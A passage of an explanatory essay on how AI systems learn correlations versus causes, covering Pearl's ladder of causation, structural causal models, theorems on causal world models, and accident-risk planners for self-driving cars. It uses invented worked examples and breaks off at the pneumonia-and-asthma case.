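# Correlation and causal understanding in AI systems, and what the gap means for reasoning about accidents

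## What separates predicting an event from knowing its cause?

Two events are correlated, or associated, when seeing one changes the probability of the other. One event causes another when it helps to bring it about. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn associations from records of past cases, and these are often enough for forecasting. They may not be enough for deciding what to do, because an action can change the conditions that produced the records. Accidents are a hard case of this problem. A self-driving car about to hit a pedestrian has perhaps a second to act, and the injury depends on what it does. Afterwards, investigators and families want to know why the crash happened.

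### Clouds, umbrellas and rain

In an invented record of 100 days in one town, 40 days are cloudy, and rain falls on 20 of those and on no others. Umbrellas are out on 18 of the rainy days and on 2 dry ones. Umbrellas are a better single predictor of rain than clouds are. The probability of rain is 0.9 given umbrellas (18 of 20 days) and 0.5 given clouds (20 of 40 days). A forecaster who says "rain" whenever umbrellas are out is right on 96 of the 100 days, and one who says "rain" whenever the sky is cloudy is right on 80.

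Now suppose the town bans umbrellas. Rain still falls on 20 days, and more people get wet. If some power could remove the clouds, the rain would end, even though clouds predict rain less well than umbrellas do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* begins with the common-sense idea that causal relationships are the ones people could exploit to change things. By that standard, umbrellas don't cause rain, because banning them doesn't change how often it falls.

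Clouds pass this test, so they are not merely correlated with rain. Cloud droplets are at first too small to fall. Britain's Met Office explains that they grow by colliding with one another or taking up water from the air, and fall as rain once they are too heavy to stay in the cloud. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), updrafts keep most of the water from falling, which is why a cloudy day can stay dry. The table of 100 days shows none of this. The figure of 0.5 would be the same whether clouds caused rain, rain caused clouds, or some third thing caused both.

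The causal knowledge comes from physics and, in part, from experiments on clouds. In Idaho in winter 2017, researchers released silver iodide into clouds from an aircraft. The US National Science Foundation's announcement *Scientists demonstrate that cloud seeding can generate snowfall* reports new precipitation at several sites, including snow where there had been none. The flight path produced a zigzag of seeding effects in the clouds, according to a release of the same title from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research. Snowfall that was coming anyway would be unlikely to take that shape.

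Boston Global Forum's *What AI still can't do* (2020), a partial reprint from MIT Technology Review, compares AI systems to a person who has learned that rain is more likely when there are clouds, but not that clouds cause rain. That person's belief is true, but they don't know how a change in the clouds would affect the rain.

### How a model learns to predict

Engineers train modern AI models on examples instead of writing in rules about rain or pedestrians. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual method, deep learning. A model consists of layers of small processing units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. The model receives an input and produces an output. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Leading models go through billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to continue a text.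 *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes such a model as a complicated function from a text to probabilities for what comes next. Developers can train a driving model to turn camera images into a planned path, using the path a human driver took as the right answer.

Suppose developers trained a small model on the town's 100 days. Weights that relied on clouds would leave 20 errors and weights that relied on umbrellas only 4, so the algorithm would favour the umbrellas. Training does not penalise a model for relying on an effect of rain instead of a cause. Researchers call a surface pattern like this a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the usual data but does not explain why they are right. The shortcut works while the town keeps its habits. After the ban, nobody carries an umbrella. Only 2 of the 80 days without umbrellas in the old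 record were rainy, so the model would put the chance of rain at 2.5 per cent every day, when the true figure is still 20. A difference between the conditions of training and use is called a distribution shift, and here somebody's action caused it.

After training a model to copy a record, developers usually refine it further, often by reinforcement learning, in which they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. This feedback depends on what the model did, so the process is closer to experimenting than to watching. How much either kind of training can teach a model about causes is a separate question.

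### Seeing, doing and imagining

The most widely used framework for these differences comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. It sorts questions into three levels, which *AI Can't Reason Why* (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018) calls the Ladder of Causation.

| Level | Activity | Notation | A question about an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | P(y \| x) | The car ahead has its brake lights on. How likely is a collision? |
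| Intervention | Doing | P(y \| do(x)) | If this car brakes hard now, how likely is a collision? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | P(y<sub>x</sub> \| x′, y′) | The car honked and the pedestrian stumbled into its path. Would she have done so had it not honked? |

The vertical bar means "given". The expression do(x) means that someone sets a variable to x from outside, rather than observing its value. The counterfactual expression is the probability that the outcome would have been y had the variable been x, given that the variable was actually x′ and the outcome was y′.

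Seeing a value and setting it can have different consequences, even in a simple example. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer who learns only the sum and difference of two dice. An observer who sees a sum of 2 can be certain that the difference is 0, since both dice must show a one. But if someone reports the sum as 2 regardless of what the dice show, the probability of a difference of 0 stays at 1/6, because the report doesn't change the dice.

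Pearl and Mackenzie placed the machines of 2018 at the level of association, except in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. Technical classifications are slightly finer. Bareinboim and colleagues put learning from recorded examples at association and reinforcement learning at intervention. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also puts learning from recorded examples at association, but its example of intervention is the multi-armed bandit, a program that repeatedly picks among options and observes the payoff. "AI works by correlation" is therefore too broad, even on Pearl's own scheme, because systems get their data in different ways.

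### A model of causes

A structural causal model is a single description from which one can compute answers at all three levels. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues give, it has four parts:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables that the model accounts for;
- a function for each of those variables, which produces its value from its direct causes and the background;
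- a probability for each state of the background.

An arrow from every direct cause to its effect gives the model's graph.

A car braking for a pedestrian will do as an example, again with invented numbers. The background is the weather, with rain on 20 days in 100. Drivers travel at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres an hour) on dry days and slow to 12 in rain. The brakes take 7 metres per second off the speed each second on a dry road, but only 4 on a wet one. The stopping distance is half a second of travel before the brakes act, plus the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

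stopping distance = 0.5 × speed + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

The car needs 7 + 14 = 21 metres to stop on dry days and 6 + 18 = 24 metres on wet days. Someone who had only the speeds and the stopping distances would find that slower cars need more distance to stop, and might advise drivers to speed up.

The do-operator correctly predicts the effect of slowing down. *Causal Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes an intervention on a variable as overriding its usual equation and leaving all the others unchanged. So do(speed = 12) replaces the rule by which drivers choose their speed with a fixed value of 12, whatever the weather. The average stopping distance over the 100 days is then 17.8 metres, compared with 23.1 metres under do(speed = 14). Slowing down therefore shortens the stopping distance by more than 5 metres, even though the slower cars in the records needed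 3 metres more to stop.

Rain produces the reversal because it both lowers speeds and weakens braking. It is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate whether or not one affects the other. The standard example in philosophy is the barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from a 1969 work by Jeffrey. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury and also brings the storm, so the mercury level predicts the storm without causing it. Confounding can also hide an effect. Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a pricing program that finds no correlation between past toothpaste prices and sales, and so recommends a higher price. Sales then drop. The past data showed no correlation because the previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, which gave customers no reason to go elsewhere.

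An intervention on a variable removes confounding because it cuts the arrows that lead into that variable from its causes. Its effects run forward along the remaining arrows and never back, so closing an umbrella does not change the weather. In the encyclopedia's example, a cook sets the flame of a gas grill by pouring in kerosene and lighting it, without using the knob or the igniter. The new flame changes how the meat cooks but does not move the knob.

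A counterfactual needs one more step. Suppose that on a wet day a pedestrian steps out 23 metres in front of a car travelling at 12 metres per second. The car needs 24 metres to stop, so it hits her. To find out whether it would have hit her at 11 metres per second, we keep the rain and the 23 metres from the actual event, change the speed, and recalculate the stopping distance. The new distance is 20.6 metres, so the car would have stopped in time.

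When chance is involved, the three levels can give very different figures for the same treatment. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, scaled here to 1,000 patients, 250 have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors who see high blood pressure usually prescribe a drug. The drug helps resistant patients, but every patient without resistance who takes it dies.

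- Association: 74 per cent of those who take the drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not.
- Intervention: if officials gave the drug to everyone, 25 per cent would survive. If they gave it to no one, 40 per cent would.
- Counterfactual: of the patients who went without the drug and died, it would have saved about 2 per cent.

In the records, the drug appears to save lives because doctors gave it mostly to patients who had a good chance of surviving anyway. A trial that assigned the drug at random would reveal this. No trial could directly measure the 2 per cent, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the patients who died if they had been treated differently. Here we can calculate it from the functions given in the case, but an investigator of a real death would have to establish or assume those functions.

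Cloud seeding poses the same problem in practice. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, wrote in December 2024 that seeding may be effective under certain conditions, but Gizmodo noted that it is hard to estimate how much rain would have fallen without it. Some statisticians prefer theories without such counterfactual quantities. *Causal Inference* (2025) describes a decision-theoretic approach that defines causality through decisions, observations and consequences, without counterfactuals. Pearl's framework is one of several, and the counterfactual level is its most disputed part.

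### Choosing, foreseeing and explaining

Accident reasoning consists of three tasks, and they ask for different things.

To choose an action in a crash or near-crash, a system has to compare what would happen if it braked, swerved, honked or did nothing in that situation and on that road. These are questions about interventions. Records of what happened when drivers swerved are only indirect evidence of what swerving would do, because the conditions that lead drivers to swerve, such as a blocked lane or seeing a hazard late, also affect who gets hurt.

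Foreseeing means working out what will happen and to whom. Association can work well for part of this, as long as conditions stay as they were in training. For example, it is useful to know that a child near a rolling ball may run into the road, whether or not the ball is the cause. But people also respond to what a car does, and a prediction that depends on the car's own action is a question about an intervention. Pearl and Mackenzie describe a short causal chain, from liquor to impaired judgment to erratic motion, that a car could use to predict that some pedestrians will react unusually to its horn. Deciding whether a foreseen result counts as harm also requires a definition of harm.

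Explanation comes after the outcome is known. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) observes that questions about interventions typically look forward, while counterfactual questions look back at events that have already occurred. An investigator who asks whether the pedestrian would have lived had the car braked half a second earlier is asking about one crash, with that pedestrian and in that weather. The average effects of earlier braking are relevant to the answer but do not settle it. A theory without counterfactuals seems weakest here, because it provides what a driver needs before the crash, but the investigator is asking a counterfactual question.

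### What "understanding" means here

Here, an AI system understands a subject to the extent that it correctly answers questions about interventions and about what would have happened otherwise, including under changed conditions. This definition makes understanding testable. The umbrella model fails the test because its predictions go wrong once umbrellas are banned. A model that calculated stopping distances from speed and grip would pass for speeds absent from its records, but it might still fail on ice if it didn't represent ice. Understanding in this sense is a matter of degree and specific to a subject, so a system can understand braking without understanding drunk pedestrians.

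The definition resembles a family of causal accounts in philosophy, described by Queloz and Beckmann, in which understanding something means grasping what would happen if things were changed and which factors make the difference. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) suggests a similar condition for a model's inner states: a model tracks a property causally only if it represents, perhaps implicitly, how the property depends on interventions. Queloz and Beckmann also list competing accounts that identify understanding with a cluster of abilities, a grasp of how things fit together, or the compression of many cases into one rule. *Beyond World Models* (2025) declines to define understanding, arguing that philosophers have not agreed on a definition and that imposing one would produce only false precision. That is a fair warning about the concept in general, but a test needs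 a criterion, and one can check whether a system correctly answers questions about changes.

A more practical objection is that a system can reach right answers through shortcuts. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who relies on a model that scored 95 per cent on a diagnostic test. The model could have earned that score while relying heavily on shortcuts, and the doctor consults it precisely because the case at hand is unusual. They conclude that one has to examine the process inside the model as well as its record. Requiring right answers under changed conditions only partly meets this objection, because any test covers a finite number of changes, and evidence about a model's inner workings can matter for the changes nobody tested.

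The definition also does not require felt experience or concern for the people in the road, though the word ordinarily suggests both. A system could meet it with no sense of what pain or fear is like. It could also foresee an injury correctly and give it no weight in choosing what to do.

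## Can a system learn causes by learning to predict?

A system that learns only from records of what happened may predict them perfectly and still be unable to tell which causes are at work, because different causes can leave exactly the same records. Few AI systems learn from such records alone, though. Their designers build in assumptions, much of their training text describes experiments, and some systems can act and observe the result. Theorems also show that an agent that copes well enough with enough changes must have learned something about causes, however it was trained.

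### One record, two drugs

Bareinboim and colleagues state the limit on what can be learned from records precisely in what they call the causal hierarchy theorem. In almost any structural causal model, complete knowledge of associations leaves some questions about interventions open, and complete knowledge of interventions leaves some questions about counterfactuals open. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions. For any true model, some other model gives the same observed probabilities but a different answer about some intervention.

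One of their examples, scaled here to 400 patients, is a record in which 200 people took a drug, 200 did not, and half of each group survived. Two quite different mechanisms could have produced this record.

- The useless drug: one coin toss decides whether a patient takes the drug, and another decides whether the patient survives. The drug has no effect.
- The useful drug: a patient takes the drug when two coins match. Patients whose first coin is heads survive anyway, and patients with two tails die anyway. Those with tails and then heads would survive if they took the drug, but their coins don't match, so they never take it.

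| Group (100 patients each) | In the record | If everyone takes the useless drug | If everyone takes the useful drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | Survived | Survive | Survive |
| Took the drug | Died | Die | Die |
| Did not take it | Survived | Survive | Survive |
| Did not take it | Died | Die | Survive |

Giving everyone the drug would leave survival at 50 per cent if the drug is useless and raise it to 75 per cent if it is useful. A model trained on the record would learn, correctly, that patients who took the drug survived no more often than the others. Training on a million more patients would teach it the same thing, because each group would still make up a quarter of the total. Knowing the order of events wouldn't help either, because under both mechanisms patients take the drug before they survive or die.

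Records can also be consistent with either direction of causation. Another example in the same chapter has three on-off variables in a chain, each copying the one before it with occasional errors. If the error rate is 10 per cent at each step, switching the first variable on means the last will be on 82 per cent of the time. A chain running in the opposite direction would produce identical data, but switching the first variable on would then have no effect on the last, which would be on half the time.

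Scientists infer causes from observations by adding assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes justifying these either by expert knowledge of the subject or by an argument that the assumption rules out only a negligible share of the possible models. A common assumption of the second kind is faithfulness, which is roughly that causal effects don't vanish from the data by cancelling out exactly. Bareinboim and colleagues note that researchers who accept assumptions like this can often recover parts of the causal graph from observations alone. Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption, but it would be wrong in the case of the useful drug, where the benefit cancels out because the patients whom the drug would save are the ones who don't take it.

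The amount of missing information can be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every question about observations, but the description needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the system's size. This is a worst case, and the gap may be smaller in ordinary systems.

### What coping with change requires

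Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, start from the other end. They take an agent that already chooses well and ask what it must have learned. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its policy is its rule for choosing. A utility function gives a number for how good each outcome is. Regret is the utility that the agent can expect to lose by following its own policy instead of the best one:

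regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

The theorem is about agents whose regret stays low when the environment changes. It covers local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as fixing it, adding a constant to it or reversing it. It also covers mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random with known probabilities.

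Suppose an agent has no regret under any mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that an observer who knows the agent's utility function and the list of variables could work out, from the agent's choices alone, the causal graph of everything that affects its utility, along with all the graph's probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate model, which may lack some weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can use it to find policies that have low regret under such interventions.

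The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a resident of the invented town with clouds and rain must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Compared with leaving it at home, carrying it gains 3 points if it rains and loses 1 point if it doesn't. The resident can't see the weather, but is told which interventions are possible and how likely each is, and always makes the best choice. An observer sees only the choices.

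Let p be the chance of rain when someone makes the sky cloudy. The observer sets up a lottery in which someone makes the sky cloudy with probability q and otherwise keeps the day dry. The chance of rain is then pq, so carrying the umbrella gains 3pq − (1 − pq), or 4pq − 1. The resident leaves the umbrella at home when q is small and starts to carry it at q = 1/(4p). If the observer sees the switch at q = 0.5, p must be 0.5.

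Using a lottery between clearing the sky and making it rain, the observer learns in the same way that the chance of rain under a clear sky is zero. So changing the clouds changes the chance of rain. A third lottery, between leaving the weather alone and making it rain, shows that the ordinary chance of rain is 20 per cent. If half of all cloudy days bring rain and no clear days do, 40 per cent of days must be cloudy. The observer has worked out the town's climate without looking at the sky, by reasoning back from the rain, which matters to the resident, to the clouds that cause it. The general proof repeats this for longer chains of causes.

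Another resident might know the same records but believe that rain causes clouds. That resident would think that making the sky cloudy leaves the chance of rain at 0.2, so they would never carry an umbrella in the first lottery and would lose an average of 1 point on days when the clouds were certain. The mistake lowers their score only when somebody changes the clouds.

Richens and Everitt also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. The method found the right direction of causation about nine times in ten, even when the agent's regret could reach 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between its two options.

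The theorem requires a lot of the agent, which has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't see. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, but less of it. The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what has changed. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that copes with unannounced changes could do at least as well if it were told about them. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment, and who must judge their risks without trial and error.

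The assumption that matters most for accidents is that the agent's decision has no effect on the environment. This holds for carrying an umbrella or forecasting a collision, but not for braking, which changes where the car goes and what the pedestrian does next. Richens and Everitt expected the result to hold without this assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for agents whose actions affect their surroundings, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

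### Agents with many goals

An agent can also be flexible by pursuing new goals in a world that stays the same. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study environments with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities.

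Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. One of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely to succeed, so its choice provides some information about the probabilities. An observer can estimate all the probabilities by setting many either-or goals. Similarly, if someone can bet on "at most k heads in 100 tosses" or on "more than k heads", the value of k at which they change sides shows roughly how biased they think the coin is.

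Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let the agent's chance of success at every goal be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The observer's estimate of P is then wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an even chance (P = 0.5) and a perfect agent, goals with 51 sub-goals are enough to determine the probability to within 0.1. An agent with only half the best possible success rate would need to handle goals with 101 sub-goals for the same precision. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

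An agent that looks only one step ahead may have a world model, but it doesn't need one. Richens and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that such an agent, whose goals must come true immediately after its first action, can be optimal while its policy puts no limits on the individual probabilities. To choose the action most likely to work, the agent only needs to know which one that is, and the ranking can be the same whether the best action works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

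The result for longer plans seems fairly robust in practice, at least on a small scale. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent the researchers trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The model they recovered was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

These transition probabilities are a limited kind of causal knowledge, because they describe the effects of the agent's own actions. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new environments. An agent could plan well on a wet road full of slow traffic if it knew how each of its actions would change that situation, even if it didn't know whether rain slows traffic or slow traffic causes rain. It would need to know which causes which if the environment changed,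 for example if a new speed limit slowed the traffic on dry days.

### Why the theorems are compatible

The hierarchy theorem limits what anyone can infer from a given kind of data. The world-model theorems assume that an agent performs well and show what it must know to do so, but they don't address how it learned this. Richens and Everitt place no restriction on the training data, and they typically assume that agents learn from interventions as well as observations.

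Suppose a health ministry is about to give one of the two drugs to all 400 patients, and an agent must forecast how many will survive. The right answer is 200 if the drug is useless and 300 if it is useful. An agent that has only the record, and nothing to favour one mechanism over the other, must make the same forecast in both cases, so it will be off by at least 50 in one of them. It can't have low regret in both, so the world-model theorem doesn't show that it has a causal model. Richens and Everitt describe adapting to new conditions as a task with a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data and the built-in assumptions don't determine the causes, no training method can guarantee good performance when conditions change.

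These results don't settle whether any current system understands causes. A language model could have causal knowledge despite the hierarchy theorem, because its training text may include the results of experiments and its design may embody assumptions that happen to be right. The world-model theorems apply only to a system that performs well across the whole required range of changes or goals, and a good score on a finite test can't establish that. Even where the theorems apply, they show only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their proof does not show the agent using a world model to plan.

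Evidence about a particular system has to come from examining it. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 study by Li and colleagues of a small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the model. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. This is good evidence that learning to predict can teach a system more than surface patterns. But Othello is an easy case. The moves in a game record fully determine the position of the pieces, so there is no hidden common cause to mislead the model, as there often is in records of traffic or illness.

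### Experiments in the training data

Judea Pearl has argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data remains at the level of association, however sophisticated it is. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that data a system receives passively need not be purely observational. A report of an experiment still records the result of an intervention, even if the reader did not perform it. Language models train on text that contains many accounts of people who changed something, saw what happened and explained why, including scientific articles and programmers' descriptions of how they fixed a bug.

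One study tested whether a neural network could learn to experiment purely by imitation. Each round had a new causal graph linking five variables, A to E. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The network was trained only to copy the expert's actions. D never affected E in the training rounds, even indirectly, but it was a major influence on E in the test rounds, and the network had to discover this through its own experiments. It earned close to the maximum reward, and its actions matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations.

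During passive training, the network learned a method for finding causes. It learned the facts about D and E by intervening during the test, and follow-up experiments confirmed that observing the variables was not enough. The result is therefore consistent with the hierarchy theorem, but it undercuts the claim that passive training rules out causal skill.

Explanations can supply information that is missing from the data. In another of their experiments, the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture together, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the three features no longer coincided in one object, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations served as an assumption about which feature mattered, and the networks would presumably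 have followed false explanations just as closely.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It played a text version of the same game, in which it could alter objects to find out which feature mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples covering two of the three features, and the model had to discover and use the third. It could do this only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. Chinchilla is old by today's standards, so its failure without explanations is weak evidence about current models. Its success with them still shows that training only to predict the next word can be enough for a system to experiment sensibly in a simple setting.

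*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) similarly argues that a language model trained on scientific writing learns regularities in how people state causal claims, and that these match real causes because the writers understood those causes. This seems right, but it means the model depends on what people have already worked out and written down. A model could learn from thousands of texts that wet roads lengthen stopping distances, yet have nothing comparable to draw on for an unusual junction. Lampinen and colleagues cite critics who go further and argue that language models only recite the causal knowledge in their data. Benchmark results bear on that dispute more directly than any theorem does, but they are uneven.

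Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal graphs were small and had no feedback loops, and that the set of possible experiments was small. They expect systems that also learn by acting to develop more robust causal strategies, and they accept that confounding remains a difficulty for passive learners. One form of confounding affects any system that imitates experts, because the learner may copy an expert's action without the reason for it if the expert is responding to something the learner can't see. For example, if a driver brakes because of a child outside the camera's view, the recording shows the braking but not the child.

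### Learning by acting

A system that acts can produce its own interventional data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes learning from another agent's recorded behaviour, which it calls off-policy learning, from online learning, in which an agent tries out its policy in the real environment and observes what happens. Both are reinforcement learning, but only an online learner sees the results of its own choices. A language model intervenes in this sense when it runs a program, reads the error message and changes a line. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting text may give language models some implicit knowledge of the world, and that further training on records of actions and their results can help them better predict the effects of actions.

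*One Life to Learn* (2025) shows that even undirected activity can be informative. It presents a system that infers explicit rules for a video-game world with an element of chance, using a limited period of exploration in which no one tells it what to try. To check the rules, the researchers used them to simulate rival plans in three scenarios. In one, the player must mine stone, which requires a wooden pickaxe. The simulation correctly predicted that the plan without the pickaxe would fail and the other would succeed. In all three scenarios, it ranked the plans in the same order as the real game did, including over sequences of more than 30 steps.

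A system can experiment freely in a game because failure does no harm, but a self-driving car can't safely test swerving near people. Developers can let it practise in a simulator, but there it learns the causes they programmed, which may differ from those on the road. What a system learns by acting also depends on what it can change. A language model that experiments with software gains direct evidence about software, but not about braking on ice.

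Even unlimited experiments would not answer every question about an accident, because the hierarchy theorem also separates interventions from counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues extend their drug example with a third mechanism, under which half the patients survive only if they take the drug and the other half only if they don't. A randomised trial would find 50 per cent survival with the drug and 50 per cent without it, the same as for the useless drug. If the drug was useless, a patient who took it and died would have died anyway. Under the third mechanism, she would certainly have lived without it. No trial of any size could distinguish these two mechanisms. An investigator of a single crash faces the same problem, even after repeated braking tests.

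## How can a system rank its options by past data and still choose wrongly?

Before a crash, a system commonly chooses an action by predicting the results of each option, scoring their severity and taking the option with the lowest expected severity. The predictions often draw on records of what happened when somebody took that action. Even if they match the records exactly, the system can still rank the options wrongly because of confounding.

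### Putting a cost on each outcome

To find the expected cost of an action, the system multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability under that action, then adds up the results. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, give an example in which a ball rolls into a quiet street and a child runs after it. They set the cost of a death at 1,869,000, of a serious injury at 162,000 and of no accident at 7,100. Suppose a car that carries on has a 60 per cent chance of killing the child, a 25 per cent chance of seriously injuring him and a 15 per cent chance of missing him. The expected cost is then:

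0.60 × 1,869,000 + 0.25 × 162,000 + 0.15 × 7,100 = 1,162,965

Stopping would add only 28,000 in lost time, comfort and efficiency, so the car should stop. On a busy highway, however, it should carry on. The expected cost of carrying on is 868,190, but an abrupt stop would add 1,878,000 because the vehicle behind would hit the car and might kill its passengers.

Kraus and colleagues use this comparison to judge legal liability, but a car could use the same arithmetic to choose its actions. They also point out that minimising cost can favour doing nothing, since a car that stays still incurs no cost. A useful planner must therefore count delay too, and its designers must decide how to weigh delay against a death.

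### Death as a number in a vehicle planner

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that shows exactly where possible deaths enter the calculation. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each path poses to each road user. It sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless it has no others. It then gives each remaining path a penalty score and picks the path with the lowest score.

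Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner works out collision probabilities from those predictions. Harm is a number between 0 and 1 that depends largely on how much the collision would change a road user's velocity:

change in velocity = (other party's mass / combined mass) × relative speed

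If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 12 metres per second hits a stationary 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 11.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6. A curve fitted to US crash records converts the change in velocity and the area of impact into the probability of an injury that doctors would rate as serious or worse. Death has no separate weight, and Geisslinger and colleagues decline to say whether it is worse than an injury that limits someone for life.

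The planner combines these risks according to several principles, and the designers have to set a weight for each. Suppose braking has a 20 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian, with a harm of 0.3, and swerving has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist, with a harm of 0.8. The risks are 0.06 and 0.04, so a planner that minimised total risk would swerve, while one that minimised the worst possible harm, however unlikely, would brake. The published planner includes both principles, penalises unequal risks, and gives somewhat less weight to risks to people who are responsible for the danger.

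The researchers ran 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights. Their planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to less risk than a planner that protected only its own car, at little extra risk to the car. The accidents in the simulations mostly fitted this pattern, but there were few of them, and the total harm to road users outside the car was similar under both planners.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that this planner estimates risk only from the car's side. A driver with the car in her blind spot, for example, faces more uncertainty than the car does. They simulated 683 scenarios with a planner that also estimates the risk from other people's perspectives. The car took on about 7 to 9 per cent more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8 to 22 per cent. In both studies, the simulated road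 users did not react to the car, so neither tested how well a planner predicts people's responses to its actions.

These planners have a partial causal model, because they compute where the car would be on each path. The risk of error is greater when a system estimates an action's effect directly from records of people who chose that action.

### Brake or swerve

Here is an invented log of 1,000 emergencies in which a driver either braked or swerved. Some emergencies were severe, for example because the driver saw the hazard late.

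| Emergencies | Braked | Deaths after braking | Swerved | Deaths after swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (800) | 760 | 38 (5%) | 40 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Severe (200) | 40 | 16 (40%) | 160 | 32 (20%) |
| All (1,000) | 800 | 54 (6.75%) | 200 | 33 (16.5%) |

A system that used only the bottom row would rate swerving as more than twice as deadly as braking. Yet swerving had the lower death rate in both mild and severe emergencies. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Braking looks safer overall because drivers mostly braked when the danger was small.

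To choose well, the system needs to know how many people would die if every driver braked, and how many if every driver swerved. If severity is the only confounder, the log is enough to calculate this. The method is to take the death rate at each level of severity and weight it by how common that level is among all emergencies:

P(death | do(brake)) = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

P(death | do(swerve)) = 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 6%

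Identification means showing that the available data determine a causal quantity under stated assumptions. Here, the identified death rates rank swerving above braking, reversing the raw ranking. The drivers in the log had 87 deaths. A system that followed the raw rates and always braked would have 120, more than the drivers it learned from, while one that always swerved would have 60. Giving death more weight would not correct the raw ranking, because it multiplies both rates by the same number.

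If nobody had recorded severity, only the bottom row would be left. That row fits the story above, in which swerving is safer, but it also fits a world in which drivers brake or swerve out of habit, whatever the danger, and swerving really is deadlier. More records of the same kind would not show which is true, just as they could not distinguish the useless drug from the useful one.

Without further assumptions, the bottom row gives only wide ranges of possible deaths. If all 1,000 drivers had braked, the 54 deaths among those who did brake would still have occurred, and anywhere from none to all of the other 200 emergencies might have been fatal, for a total between 54 and 254. If all had swerved, the total would be between 33 and 833. These ranges overlap, so the data can't show which action is better.

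Recording severity badly can be as harmful as not recording it. If the log's keeper had mislabelled the severity of one emergency in ten at random, the same adjustment would give about 8.1 per cent for braking and 10.9 per cent for swerving, again ranking the two options in the wrong order.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a medical project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, report that the most accurate models were neural networks. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the networks gave the one who died the higher risk score 86 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simpler method. But another system,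 which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

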